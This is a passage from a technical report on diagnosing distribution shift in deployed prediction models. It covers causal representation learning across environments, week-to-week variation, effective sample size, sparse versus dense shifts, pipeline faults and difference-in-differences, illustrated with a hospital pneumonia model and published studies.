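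In the pattern that fails, the scanner and age change only when severity does. Severity is constant in all three environments, so the procedure has no disturbed environment in which to find severity's direction.

The failing pattern would be enough if the hospital had measured the factors. Suppose each move is one unit and the linear form holds. The score change in C minus the change in A gives the weight of age, and C minus B gives the weight of the scanner. Subtracting the scanner's weight from the change in A leaves the weight of severity. Lee and colleagues need the stricter condition because the investigator doesn't know what the factors are or which of them moved.

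#### Ten factors from five environments

Five environments can separate ten factors if each factor moves in a different pair of environments. With the environments numbered 1 to 5, the ten pairs are 12, 13, 14, 15, 23, 24, 25, 34, 35 and 45. Of any two pairs, each contains an environment that the other lacks. For example, of the two factors with pairs 12 and 13, environment 2 moves only the first and environment 3 moves only the second. Each environment moves four of the ten factors.

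The separation condition requires that no factor's set of environments contain another's. By Sperner's theorem, five environments allow at most ten such sets, so they cannot separate eleven factors. Six environments can separate up to 20 factors, and ten can separate up to 252. If each environment moved only one factor, ten factors would need ten environments.

These numbers apply to recovering the factors. In the linear drift equation, five changes in the mean score would not determine ten weights. Lee and colleagues need only five disturbed environments because they use all the variation and covariation in the data, not just averages.

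### Two auxiliary environments for observed variables

Montagna and Locatello need only two environments besides the base, however many variables there are. But they solve a different problem, in which the causal variables are already observed, as they might be in a table of loan applicants, and the aim is to find which ones affect which others. This matters for the attribution methods that need a causal graph.

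Each variable depends on its causes and on its own independent source of noise. There must be no causal loops or hidden common causes. The function from the noise sources to the variables must be invertible and stay the same in all three environments, while every noise source must shift.

Let p_0 be the density of the data in the base environment, and p_1 and p_2 the densities in the auxiliary ones. For each variable x_i, the calculation uses the ratio

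R_i = [∂ log p_0/∂x_i − ∂ log p_1/∂x_i] / [∂ log p_0/∂x_i − ∂ log p_2/∂x_i].

If x_i affects no other variable, the causal function multiplies the top and bottom of R_i by the same amount and cancels. R_i then depends only on the noise source of x_i, so it is independent of all the other variables. The investigator looks for a variable that passes this test, places it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats with the rest.

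Montagna and Locatello tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 cases per environment. The estimated order wrongly ruled out about 10% of the true causal arrows with three variables and 30% with 20, compared with about 50% for a random order. Using five or seven environments instead of three brought no clear improvement.

The number of environments needed doesn't grow with the number of variables, because the ban on causal loops greatly restricts the possible functions. Without the ban, it would have to grow. The method is of little use for an X-ray, since a pixel isn't a causal variable and disease affects many pixels at once. Hidden common causes can also rule it out for loans. A recession, for example, may lower applicants' incomes and raise their debts without appearing in the table.

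### Finding only which factors changed

Someone investigating drift may not need to recover every latent factor. Chen and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to find which factors' mechanisms changed, even if the changes are soft and affect several factors. They run linear ICA in each environment, match the noise components by the shapes of their distributions, and compare how each component depends on the data. If that dependence differs between the environments by more than a sign flip, the corresponding factor's mechanism has changed.

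Their example is a 50-question personality test taken in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with five latent traits. A trait can have a different average in two countries and still not be on the list of traits whose mechanisms changed, because the difference may come entirely from a change in the mechanism of another trait that affects it.

The method requires linear mixing and noise that is mostly not normally distributed. The noise distribution must have a different shape for each factor, and these shapes must be the same in every environment. The method also identifies factors only by number, so someone would still have to work out that factor 3, for example, is the type of scanner.

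| Result | What it recovers | How factors produce the data | What changes | Environments for ten factors or variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | Independent factors | Any smooth invertible function | Each factor's distribution, in varied ways | 21 |
| Ng and colleagues | Linked factors, some still mixed | Any smooth invertible function | Several mechanisms, softly or hard | 36 with 15 links, and more to find the arrows |
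| Lee and colleagues | Factors and their causal arrows | Linear function | Several factors, which become constant | 5, plus an undisturbed one at two noise levels |
| Montagna and Locatello | Causal arrows between observed variables | The variables are already observed | Every noise source | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which factors' mechanisms changed | Linear function | Several mechanisms, softly or hard | 2 |

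### Whether natural drift meets the conditions

Three years of monthly data give a hospital 36 datasets, as many as Ng and colleagues' first condition needs for ten factors and 15 links. But the months must differ from the base in 35 independent ways. If most months differ only in how bad the season is, the later ones add almost nothing. Ng and colleagues note that their conditions almost always hold when the noise levels and causal functions are random in each environment, but hospital seasons are far from random. Every winter may bring older patients, more severe disease and more portable scans, in which case these three factors change together and even ten winters of data would not separate them.

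Drift also rarely cuts a factor off from its causes. In winter, more patients get portable scans, but the sickest are still the most likely to get them. Removing every portable scanner would come closest to a hard intervention, since scanner type would then be the same for everyone and no longer depend on severity. It is difficult to think of an event that would make every patient equally ill. Lee and colleagues suggest gene-editing experiments as an application because researchers can disrupt several genes at once, and these experiments are a much better fit than hospital records.

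Drift may separate factors. Schölkopf and colleagues propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the data usually comes from changes in only a few mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) shows that if this is true, an investigator can recover the whole causal structure with high probability. It also notes that learning is impossible if the changes can be arbitrary.

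Sparse changes help to separate factors only if different factors change on different occasions. Montagna and Locatello instead require every noise source to shift, so a shift that suits one theorem may be useless for another. They acknowledge that their requirement is a strong assumption for large graphs, although an investigator can check it from the data.

Even ideal shifts may not be enough in practice. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) photographed a light source through two rotating polarisers. They controlled five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. They took 10,000 images in each of six environments, one undisturbed and five that each shifted the average of one factor. A method designed for such data recovered the factors with a mean correlation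 of only 0.285, where 1 is perfect. On simulated images without the real system's noise, the mean correlation was 0.891.

A network trained with the true settings could recover them from the images, so the images did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues blame the failure on the method's sensitivity to noise. Two methods of other kinds also failed to recover the factors consistently, though they did about as badly on the simulated images. The experiment didn't test the theorems of Ng, Lee or Montagna and their colleagues, so it doesn't refute them. But hospital images are more complicated than these photographs, and real drift is less orderly than five separate shifts. An investigator who can measure the likely factors, even roughly, should do that before trying to recover them from pixels.

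Good predictions in every environment seen so far may not be enough reason to settle on a representation. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, warn that two models of the data can agree under all the observed conditions and disagree under new ones. The two shifts in the invented hospital left the same kind of uncertainty because they were nearly identical.

### From factors in the data to factors the model uses

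These theorems concern the data, not the deployed model. Suppose a hospital runs two pneumonia models on the same images. The scores of one depend only on severity, and those of the other only on beam strength. An investigator who applied any of the methods to the images would recover the same factors in both cases. Finding out which model uses which factor takes a further test:

1. Recover the factors and an estimate of h from images in several environments.
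2. Name the factors by comparing them with records for a sample of patients, since the theorems supply no names.
3. Rebuild each image from its recovered factors without changing them, and check that the frozen model gives it about the same score as the original.
4. Change one recovered factor, leave the others fixed, rebuild the image and rerun the model.

The recovered factors have no natural units, because the theorems allow each one to be stretched or reversed. An investigator can still compare their effects on the score by moving each factor from its 10th to its 90th percentile.

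This controlled test depends on how well the factors were recovered. If the recovered beam strength still contains some severity, as Ng and colleagues' theorem allows, changing it will also change severity. The score could then rise even if the model ignores the beam. Where records exist, the investigator should check whether the rebuilt images still show the same severity. If the images can't be rebuilt well enough, the investigator can instead compare the scores of real patients who differ in one recovered factor and match on the others, though this gives weaker evidence.

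An investigator could also apply the methods to a layer's activations instead of the model's input images. The recovered factors would then be ones that the layer encodes. But networks often discard information between layers. If the network has discarded part of a factor, the function from factors to activations is no longer invertible, and the theorems that require invertibility don't apply. Even a successful recovery would show only that the layer encodes the factors, so the investigator would still have to change the activations to test whether the model uses those factors.

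## Sampling error, overlap and ordinary variation between periods

The theorems about environments assume unlimited data from each environment. In practice, investigators often have many records but few environments. They might have 100,000 records a week but only one week in which the scanners changed. That many records make each week's average precise, but they can't show whether that one week would have been unusual without the scanner change.

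### The week as the unit of comparison

Suppose a hospital network runs a frozen model on 100,000 patients a week, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of a week's mean score is

0.3 / √100,000 ≈ 0.001.

In the week when the network brings in more portable scanners, the mean score is 0.03 above its long-run average. That difference is about 30 standard errors, which looks decisive.

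But the standard error covers only chance variation in which patients arrive under that week's conditions. Those conditions also vary from week to week, with infections, holidays and staffing. If ordinary weekly means have a standard deviation of 0.02, a rise of 0.03 is only 1.5 standard deviations. If those means are normally distributed, about one ordinary week in 15 would show a rise at least that large.

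The variance of a weekly mean has two parts:

σ²/n + τ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of patients and τ is the standard deviation between weeks. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) derives a similar split for data whose distribution has shifted at random. More patients reduce σ²/n but leave τ² unchanged. Here σ²/τ² = 0.3²/0.02² = 225, so the week's 100,000 patients estimate the long-run average about as well as 225 patients would if weeks didn't vary. Small datasets have less of this problem. As *Calibrated inference* (2022) notes, an investigator can ignore the variation between distributions when sampling error is much larger.

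More weeks of data make a lasting rise easier to detect. With ten independent weeks before the change and ten after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.009, so a rise of 0.03 is 3.4 standard errors.

The same reasoning applies to sites and user groups. If one hospital changes its scanners and another doesn't, the comparison has two units, however many patients each hospital treats. Card and Krueger's 410 restaurants were in only two states, so anything else that happened in one state that year could have affected all its restaurants at once.

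#### Neighbouring weeks

Nearby weeks are usually correlated (autocorrelation), because an epidemic or a staff shortage lasts longer than seven days. Suppose a week's deviation from the average has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. Ten such weeks give about as much information about the average as four independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises to about 0.014, so the rise of 0.03 is only just over two standard errors.

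The network can measure this variation directly by repeating the ten-week comparison at earlier dates when nothing important is known to have changed. This takes a long history, because three years contain only seven separate 20-week blocks. Even if the scanners made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that the change being investigated was larger than all seven earlier ones.

### Overlap and effective sample size

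Reweighting old records to match new ones has a cost. Unequal weights make an average less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

In the earlier example of reweighting by age, patients over 75 made up 20% of the old records and were counted twice, while the rest were counted 0.75 times. With 1,000 old records, the weights add up to 200 × 2 + 800 × 0.75 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 200 × 4 + 800 × 0.5625 = 1,250. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,250 = 800, a modest loss from the original 1,000.

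A larger shift can reduce the effective sample size much more. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 old images are portable, compared with 50% of the new ones. Each of the ten old portable images gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 990 gets about 0.505, so half the result depends on ten patients. The weights still add up to 1,000, but their squares add up to about 25,250, which leaves an effective sample size of about 40.

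If the old data contain no portable images at all, every old image gets the same weight and the effective sample size stays at 1,000, even though half the new cases have no counterpart in the old data. Investigators should therefore also check what share of the new cases resemble any of the old ones.

Weights that come from a classifier can also be unstable. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* uses logistic regression to estimate the probability p that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the new site, and weights each old patient by p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, 0.98 gives 49 and 0.99 gives 99, so when the sites are easy to tell apart, an error of 0.01 in p can roughly double a patient's weight.

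Reweighting can also fail because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, trained models on census data from California and Puerto Rico to predict incomes in other American states. They first weighted each person by similarity to the target state. For Texas, the error fell and then rose as they added more Puerto Rican data. The error stayed low when they instead gave all records from the same source equal weight, and chose each source's weight to match the target state's mix of occupations.

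Effective sample size counts records, not weeks. Even 800 effective records from a single week are evidence from one week.

### Rare outcomes and late labels

The detection rate is measured only on patients who have the disease. If 0.1% of the 100,000 patients scored in a week have it, that week's rate depends on 100 people. At a true rate of 80%, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The difference between two such weeks has a standard error of about 0.057, so a fall from 80% to 72% is only 1.4 standard errors, before counting any ordinary variation between weeks.

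A rare factor also has little effect on the mean score. If the share of patients with the disease doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the mean can change by at most 0.001, even if the disease moves a patient's score from 0 to 1. Ordinary variation between weeks would hide that change. Comparing the scores of patients with and without the disease is far more informative.

Outcomes may also arrive late. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model did much worse on customers who joined after a marketing campaign, but the company found this out only months later, when it could see who had left. Other factors can change during a long wait. The earliest outcomes may also be unrepresentative. For example, the first defaults a bank sees come from borrowers who defaulted quickly.

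### Searching many candidate factors

An investigator who doesn't know what caused a change may compare the weekly scores with dozens of recorded factors. Over 20 independent weeks, a factor unrelated to the scores has a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44. If 50 such factors are independent of one another, the chance that at least one correlates this strongly is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Among the 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder, about 100 would correlate this strongly by chance.

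A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, each has to pass a test at 0.1%, which raises the required correlation to about 0.68. The count should include every subgroup, date and layer the investigator tried, not only those in the final report. Autocorrelation makes false matches even more common, since any two series that rise over the same 20 weeks will be correlated.

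Checking the winning factor on data from other weeks or other sites is a stronger safeguard. If an investigator instead splits one week's patients in half, both halves share whatever was unusual about that week, so a factor that matched the scores by coincidence in the first half will probably match them in the second.

### A few large changes or many small ones

How far an investigator can trace a shift to its source depends on what real shifts are like, and researchers disagree about this.

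According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, few mechanisms change at a time. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, because only the changed parts need updating. Sparse shifts can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose pneumonia affects which scanner patients get, with 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of the others getting a portable one. If pneumonia rises from 20% to 40% of patients, only one mechanism has changed. Someone who drew the arrow from scanner to pneumonia would need two changes to explain the same data: the share of patients who get a portable scanner rises from 32% to 44%, and the share of those patients with pneumonia rises from 50% to 73%. Perry and colleagues count such changes over all pairs of environments and prove that the true causal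 graph has the lowest count.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes the narrower assumption that each elementary action changes at most one mechanism. Replacing a scanner might be an elementary action, but moving a model to another hospital combines many actions, so it could change almost every mechanism.

On the other view, shifts are dense. Jeong and Rothenhäusler model a shift as many small random changes that make some kinds of case slightly more common and others slightly less, so both the inputs and their relation to the outcome change. If every mechanism changes a little, both directions of the arrow between pneumonia and scanner require two changes, and we can't find the right direction by counting changes. The random changes also add variance that remains however many records we collect, like τ² in the weekly example.

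Suppose we divide the change in each measurement's mean by its sampling error, for many uncorrelated measurements. If the dense view is right, the results should follow a normal distribution that is wider than sampling error alone would produce. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found this pattern when they compared gene activity in different human tissues, using 1,000 random pairs of genes.

Newer evidence is mixed. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found the predicted pattern in sales of 50 items at ten stores. In an American survey of blood lead levels, 2001 and 2005 differed little beyond sampling error, but the random model didn't fit the difference between 1999 and 2017. The model only partly fitted Medicare payments in different states. They suggest that some datasets contain both random changes and a more structured shift.

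#### Replication studies

Multi-site replication projects are a good place to look for dense shifts, because many laboratories run the same experiment and try to keep everything the same. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. From each site's result, they calculated a range that should contain another site's result 95% of the time. When they assumed that the sites had the same distribution, results fell outside these ranges more than 5% of the time. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, education, income and politics didn't fix this, and sometimes made it worse.

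The unrecorded differences were still somewhat predictable. Jin and colleagues found that, on a common scale, outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics usually changed no more than the characteristics themselves did. Ranges based on this relation were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ranges.

For a deployed model, this suggests a rough way to estimate ordinary variation without years of history. If a week's recorded patient characteristics typically differ from their long-run averages by 0.067 of a standard deviation, then under the random model the mean score should typically differ by about 0.067 × 0.3 = 0.02. Jin and colleagues limit their findings to settings where differences arise unintentionally, which excludes, for example, deliberately recruiting a different group. Ordinary weekly variation meets that condition much better than a change caused by replacing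 a scanner.

#### Refugee placement and early education

Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, tested the dense view on a problem with late labels. They wanted to predict how much of their first two years asylum seekers in the Netherlands would spend in work. For people who arrived in the summer of 2018, the latest complete two-year outcomes came from people who had arrived before June 2016. Their method uses first-year employment to bring in newer data:

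1. In the older group, learn to predict two-year employment from background and first-year employment.
2. Apply that prediction to people who arrived up to June 2017, whose first-year employment is known.
3. Learn to predict the result from background alone, and use this model for new arrivals.

Bansak and colleagues' method had a mean squared error 20% to 25% lower than two simpler methods, one using only the old two-year outcomes and the other predicting first-year employment instead. This is good evidence that newer data helped, but weak evidence that the shift was dense, because the result also fits a shift that left one mechanism stable. Bansak and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as the other two when the link from background and first-year employment to two-year employment stays fixed and the other changes average out to zero.

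Bansak and colleagues also tested the same method on predicting second-grade test scores, using records of 3,033 pupils in Tennessee. It did about as well as the alternatives, or better, at every level of shift. However, they created the shift by randomly shuffling pupils' characteristics, so the test shows how the method handles random shifts but not whether schools change in that way.

#### Tracing a change against a noisy background

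Tests of sparse methods have a similar limitation. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights old data and identifies the features behind a change in performance. Its 292 sparse covariate shifts each come from splitting a dataset by one category of one feature, which guarantees that each shift has a single source.

Both views can be right about the same hospital. The mix of patients may vary from week to week for hundreds of small reasons, and a software upgrade may then greatly change one mechanism. The mammography upgrade that roughly tripled the AI's recall rate would stand out against almost any ordinary variation, but a rise of 0.03 in one week's mean score might not.

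Some methods, including that of Budhathoki and colleagues, first test which mechanisms changed. If most mechanisms shift at least slightly between periods, a test that allows only for sampling error will find that nearly every mechanism has changed once there are enough records. A better test compares each mechanism's change with how much it changes between ordinary weeks.

### Whether causal features predict better elsewhere

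If causal mechanisms are stable, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should keep its accuracy in new places. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they chose the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, such as education, former smoking and sex for diabetes. They also made a longer list of features that arguably affect the outcome, and compared models trained on each list with models trained on all the features.

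Allowing for statistical error, models trained on all features had the best accuracy in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly less between domains than that of models trained on causal features. The causal model's accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, and only because it gave everyone the most common answer. Causal models did roughly that in seven tasks, which suggests that the short lists of causal features often contained too little information to be useful.

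In all five tasks with features that were consequences of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, even though a consequence's link to the outcome can break. High blood pressure can result from diabetes, for example, and a change in its treatment could break the link. The main oddity was a task that predicted whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain improved when Nastl and Hardt removed the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

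These results don't show that causal mechanisms are unstable. A symptom can add more information than a mild shift takes away, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations needed a strong shift before causal features did best. The expert lists may also have left out important causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied when causal knowledge can help in linear regression. An investigator has several candidate models, each using features whose relation to the outcome might be stable, and n labelled cases from the new domain. Choosing the best candidate reliably requires its error to be lower than the others' by at least the order of

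log(number of candidates) / n.

Large shifts tend to create such gaps. With 1,000 candidates instead of 10, the investigator needs about three times as many labelled cases to detect the same gap, because the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

A pneumonia model's continued accuracy at a new hospital does not establish that it relies on causes of the disease. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that a model that uses symptoms and other correlates may transfer better. Causal relations may also vary by place. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may improve results in Tennessee but much less in California. An analysis that attributes a change to one mechanism while holding another fixed should use outcomes from both periods to check that the fixed one stayed the same.

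## Simultaneous changes and designs that separate them

Enough weeks of data can show that scores really changed when a hospital replaced its scanners, but not that the new scanners caused the change. The hospital may have opened a new ward or connected the machines to new software in the same week. Six kinds of change often happen together.

| What changes | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
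| Users | A hospital opens an intensive-care ward | Scores and accuracy |
| Users' behaviour | Subscribers listen to less music | Scores and accuracy |
| The recording pipeline, meaning the software that collects and prepares the inputs | A database fault records zeros | Scores and accuracy |
| Label definitions | "Possible pneumonia" starts to count as positive | Measured accuracy only |
| The model or its instructions | A company edits a chatbot's standing instructions | Outputs, even for identical inputs |
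| Responses to the model | Doctors order another scan for high-scoring patients | Later inputs and outcomes |

Two of these are fairly easy to rule out. A new label definition can't affect a frozen model's scores, so an investigator can study the scores instead of accuracy. To isolate the effect of a new model or new instructions, the investigator can run the same stored inputs through both versions, as with probes after a model update. The other four can all change the inputs. To separate them, the investigator needs either records of what changed or a comparison in which only one of them changed.

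### An unmeasured change in the scanner example

In the invented hospital, shift A raised the share of patients with pneumonia by 0.1, the share of portable images by 0.5 and the mean score by 0.32. Together with shift B, this gave a weight of 0.2 for disease (a) and 0.6 for the scanner (b). Suppose that during shift A a technician also changed the contrast of the images, which added 0.10 to the mean score, and nobody recorded it. The hospital would then measure a rise of 0.42, and the equations would be

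0.1a + 0.5b = 0.42

0.4a + 0.1b = 0.14.

Multiplying the equation for shift B by five and subtracting the one for shift A leaves 1.9a = 0.28, so the disease weight comes out as 0.15 and the scanner weight as 0.81. The calculation attributes most of the contrast's effect to the scanner because, of the listed factors, the scanner changed most in shift A. If the technician had changed the contrast during shift B instead, the disease weight would have come out as 0.46, more than twice its true value, and the scanner weight as 0.55.

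The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because two weights can always fit two equations exactly. A third shift provides a check. If it raises both shares by 0.2 and leaves the contrast unchanged, the true weights give a rise of 0.16, but the wrong ones (0.15 and 0.81) predict 0.19. The mismatch shows that the calculation left something out, but not which shift the missing factor affected.

Even this check fails if the contrast always changes with the scanners. If every rise of 0.5 in the share of portable images came with a contrast change worth 0.10, every shift would give the same scanner weight, 0.8. That weight is correct for portable scanners as the hospital uses them, but it includes the effect of the contrast change. To separate the two effects, the hospital would have to adjust the contrast of stored images and rerun the model.

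### Less active customers or missing records

Leest and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong cause. They estimated the F1 score of the streaming-service model, which predicts which subscribers will leave, on new data without the new outcomes. F1 combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

Leest and colleagues compared reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs new customer records with old ones and assumes that paired customers have the same outcome. In one test, they made less active customers more common. In another, they set activity to zero for a random half of the customers to imitate a failed table join, in which the software can't match customers to their listening records. A third test combined the two changes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

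| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes happened, assuming that the F1 score hadn't changed would have worked better.

For example, suppose 20% of old customers have no recorded activity, and 60% of them leave. Among the other 80%, only 10% leave, so the overall rate is 20%. In the new data, 60% of customers have no recorded activity. If they have all stopped listening, 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% of customers will leave. But a join that failed for half of all customers would also leave 60% with no recorded activity (the original 20% plus half of the other 80%), and only 20% of customers would leave, as before. Reweighting predicts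 40% in both cases because it treats every customer with no recorded activity as one who has stopped listening, while optimal transport predicts 20% in both because it carries over the old outcomes.

The recorded activity can't settle which case is the real one, but records of the pipeline can. Many systems already log whether each join succeeded, when the software last updated a value and which version of the code produced it. Leest and colleagues use these logs as follows:

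1. Find the share of joins that failed in the new data.
2. Make the same share fail in the old data, and fill in the missing values as the live pipeline does.
3. Reweight the old customers to match the new ones, using only variables that the fault can't have affected, or only new customers whose joins succeeded.
4. Run the frozen model on the altered old records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

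On the streaming data, with faults that made values go missing, the combined method had an average error in F1 of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.157 for optimal transport. For a model that predicts loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error in F1 than the combined method (0.029 against 0.034).

Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and, in the main tests, assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. When four faults happened at once, the estimates improved as the engineers identified more of them. The method can also miss changes in the customers. In a twelve-week example, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish.

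A failed join may be more useful than a real change in behaviour for finding out what a model tracks, because it changes the model's inputs without changing the customers, much like a controlled test. In week 6 of the example, the join that supplies customer profiles failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model's performance. This suggests that performance depended little on the profiles, although they may still have affected individual scores. A fault in how the pipeline classified payments mattered most that week.

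### Extracting the same patients' data twice

Sometimes an investigator can hold the patients fixed and change only the pipeline. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did this at the University of Michigan's hospital with a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. They had trained the model on data from a research warehouse, which receives records between a day and a week late. Daily predictions needed a faster pipeline, with a delay of under eight hours.

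The model ran live from July 2020 to June 2021. Afterwards, Ötles and colleagues extracted the same patients' data again through the research warehouse.

| Patients | Pipeline | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ in the year but not in the pipeline, and the last two differ in the pipeline but not in the patients. The loss of AUROC therefore splits into

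time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

infrastructure: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016,

which add up to the total loss of 0.011. The negative number means that the model ranked the later patients slightly better. A team that compared only the earlier warehouse data with the live results might have blamed the pandemic for a loss that came from the pipeline.

To find which part of the pipeline was responsible, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. In data from the first half of the live period, replacing patients' medication histories raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. This was the largest effect among 20 such swaps, so part of it may be due to chance. The amount of disagreement between the pipelines was a poor predictor of its effect on AUROC. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but 15 of the 20 swaps changed AUROC by 0.001 or less.

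The Brier score, for which lower is better, shows the opposite pattern, rising by 0.023 with the change of year and by only 0.003 with the change of pipeline. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so the Brier score is almost the same as the model's average squared score for patients who did not. Its rise means the frozen model gave later patients higher scores, while ranking them about as well as before. The pandemic had changed which units patients stayed in, and the model's inputs included their locations, so location is a reasonable candidate for a controlled test.

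The study's evidence is weaker than its design. The 95% interval for the total loss of AUROC ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so the model may not have become worse at ranking patients. Only 157 patients in the earlier year and 188 in the later one had the infection. Ötles and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling each dataset separately. Resampling the same patients together from both pipelines would probably give a more precise estimate of the infrastructure part of the loss.

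Re-extraction also requires the old pipeline to keep running and its records to be final. Staff can later revise the dates of a medication, for example, though most changes to the Michigan records happened within 30 days of discharge.

### Difference-in-differences

A hospital can't usually scan last year's patients again on this year's machines. But it may be able to find a similar hospital where the machines didn't change. Difference-in-differences, the method behind Card and Krueger's comparison of New Jersey and Pennsylvania, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

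effect = [m_T(1) − m_T(0)] − [m_C(1) − m_C(0)].

m is the mean score, T is the group that changed, C is the comparison group, and 0 and 1 are the periods before and after the change. Suppose one hospital removes some of its portable scanners in March, which lowers its share of portable images by 0.2, while a second hospital changes nothing.

| | Mean score before March | Mean score after March | Change |
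|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that removed scanners | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Hospital that kept its scanners | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

The effect is −0.16 − (−0.04) = −0.12. Dividing by the change of −0.2 in the share of portable images gives a scanner weight of 0.6. Without the second hospital, the estimate would have been 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, because it would have included the effect of the winter infections ending.

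Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, give the real example of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which many American states extended in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, average deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the counties of those states and by 9.1 in states that had not extended it. The difference is only 0.1 when calculated from the unrounded figures, although the rise of 9.3 on its own might suggest that the insurance was harmful.

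When Baker and colleagues weighted counties by population, the difference became a fall of 2.6 deaths. The unweighted result is an average over counties, while the weighted result is an average over adults. An investigator comparing hospitals must also choose between the average hospital and the average patient, and should do so before seeing the results.

#### Parallel trends

The two hospitals may have different scores, but the comparison assumes that the gap between them would have stayed constant if neither had changed its scanners. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if, for example, only the first hospital had a bad influenza season. Investigators can't test it directly, because nobody can observe the scores the first hospital would have had if it had kept its scanners. They can check whether the gap was constant before March and whether the two hospitals have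 similar patients.

*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes handling a gap that was already narrowing by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring the effect as a departure from it. This replaces the assumption that the gap would have stayed constant with the assumption that its trend would have continued.

The result of a difference-in-differences analysis also depends on the scale used. Suppose every patient scores 0.1 at one hospital and 0.5 at the other, and an epidemic raises the log-odds of every score by 0.5. The mean score rises by 0.05 at the first hospital and by 0.12 at the second. The trends are parallel in log-odds but not in scores, so a difference-in-differences analysis of the scores would find an effect where there is none.

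The method also requires that nobody acted on the change before it happened. If staff stopped using the portable scanners in February because they knew about the coming removal, the February scores would already include part of the effect.

#### Changes in who uses the model

Data from before and after a change often come from different people, and the mix of people can shift. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) discusses a study of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger, richer and more educated than later ones. Households that went online later may have been less willing to pay for music anyway, so a comparison that ignored the change in users could overstate how much Napster reduced sales.

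A deployed model has the same problem if, for example, the hospital sends its sickest patients elsewhere once the portable scanners are gone. One remedy is to calculate the difference-in-differences separately for each kind of patient and average the results, weighted by the changed hospital's patient mix after the change. This requires each kind of patient to appear at both hospitals in both periods. It also assumes the recorded characteristics capture the differences that matter.

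The adjustment makes the estimate less precise, so Sant'Anna and Xu propose a test that compares the results with and without it. They applied the test to a study of how a tariff cut between South Africa and Mozambique affected corruption. They found no significant difference between the two sets of results, and their estimates were similar to the original study's.

#### Staggered dates

If several hospitals remove their scanners in different months, a single coinciding event is less likely to explain all the changes. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that staggered dates can also allow a partial test of parallel trends, which isn't possible when everyone changes at once.

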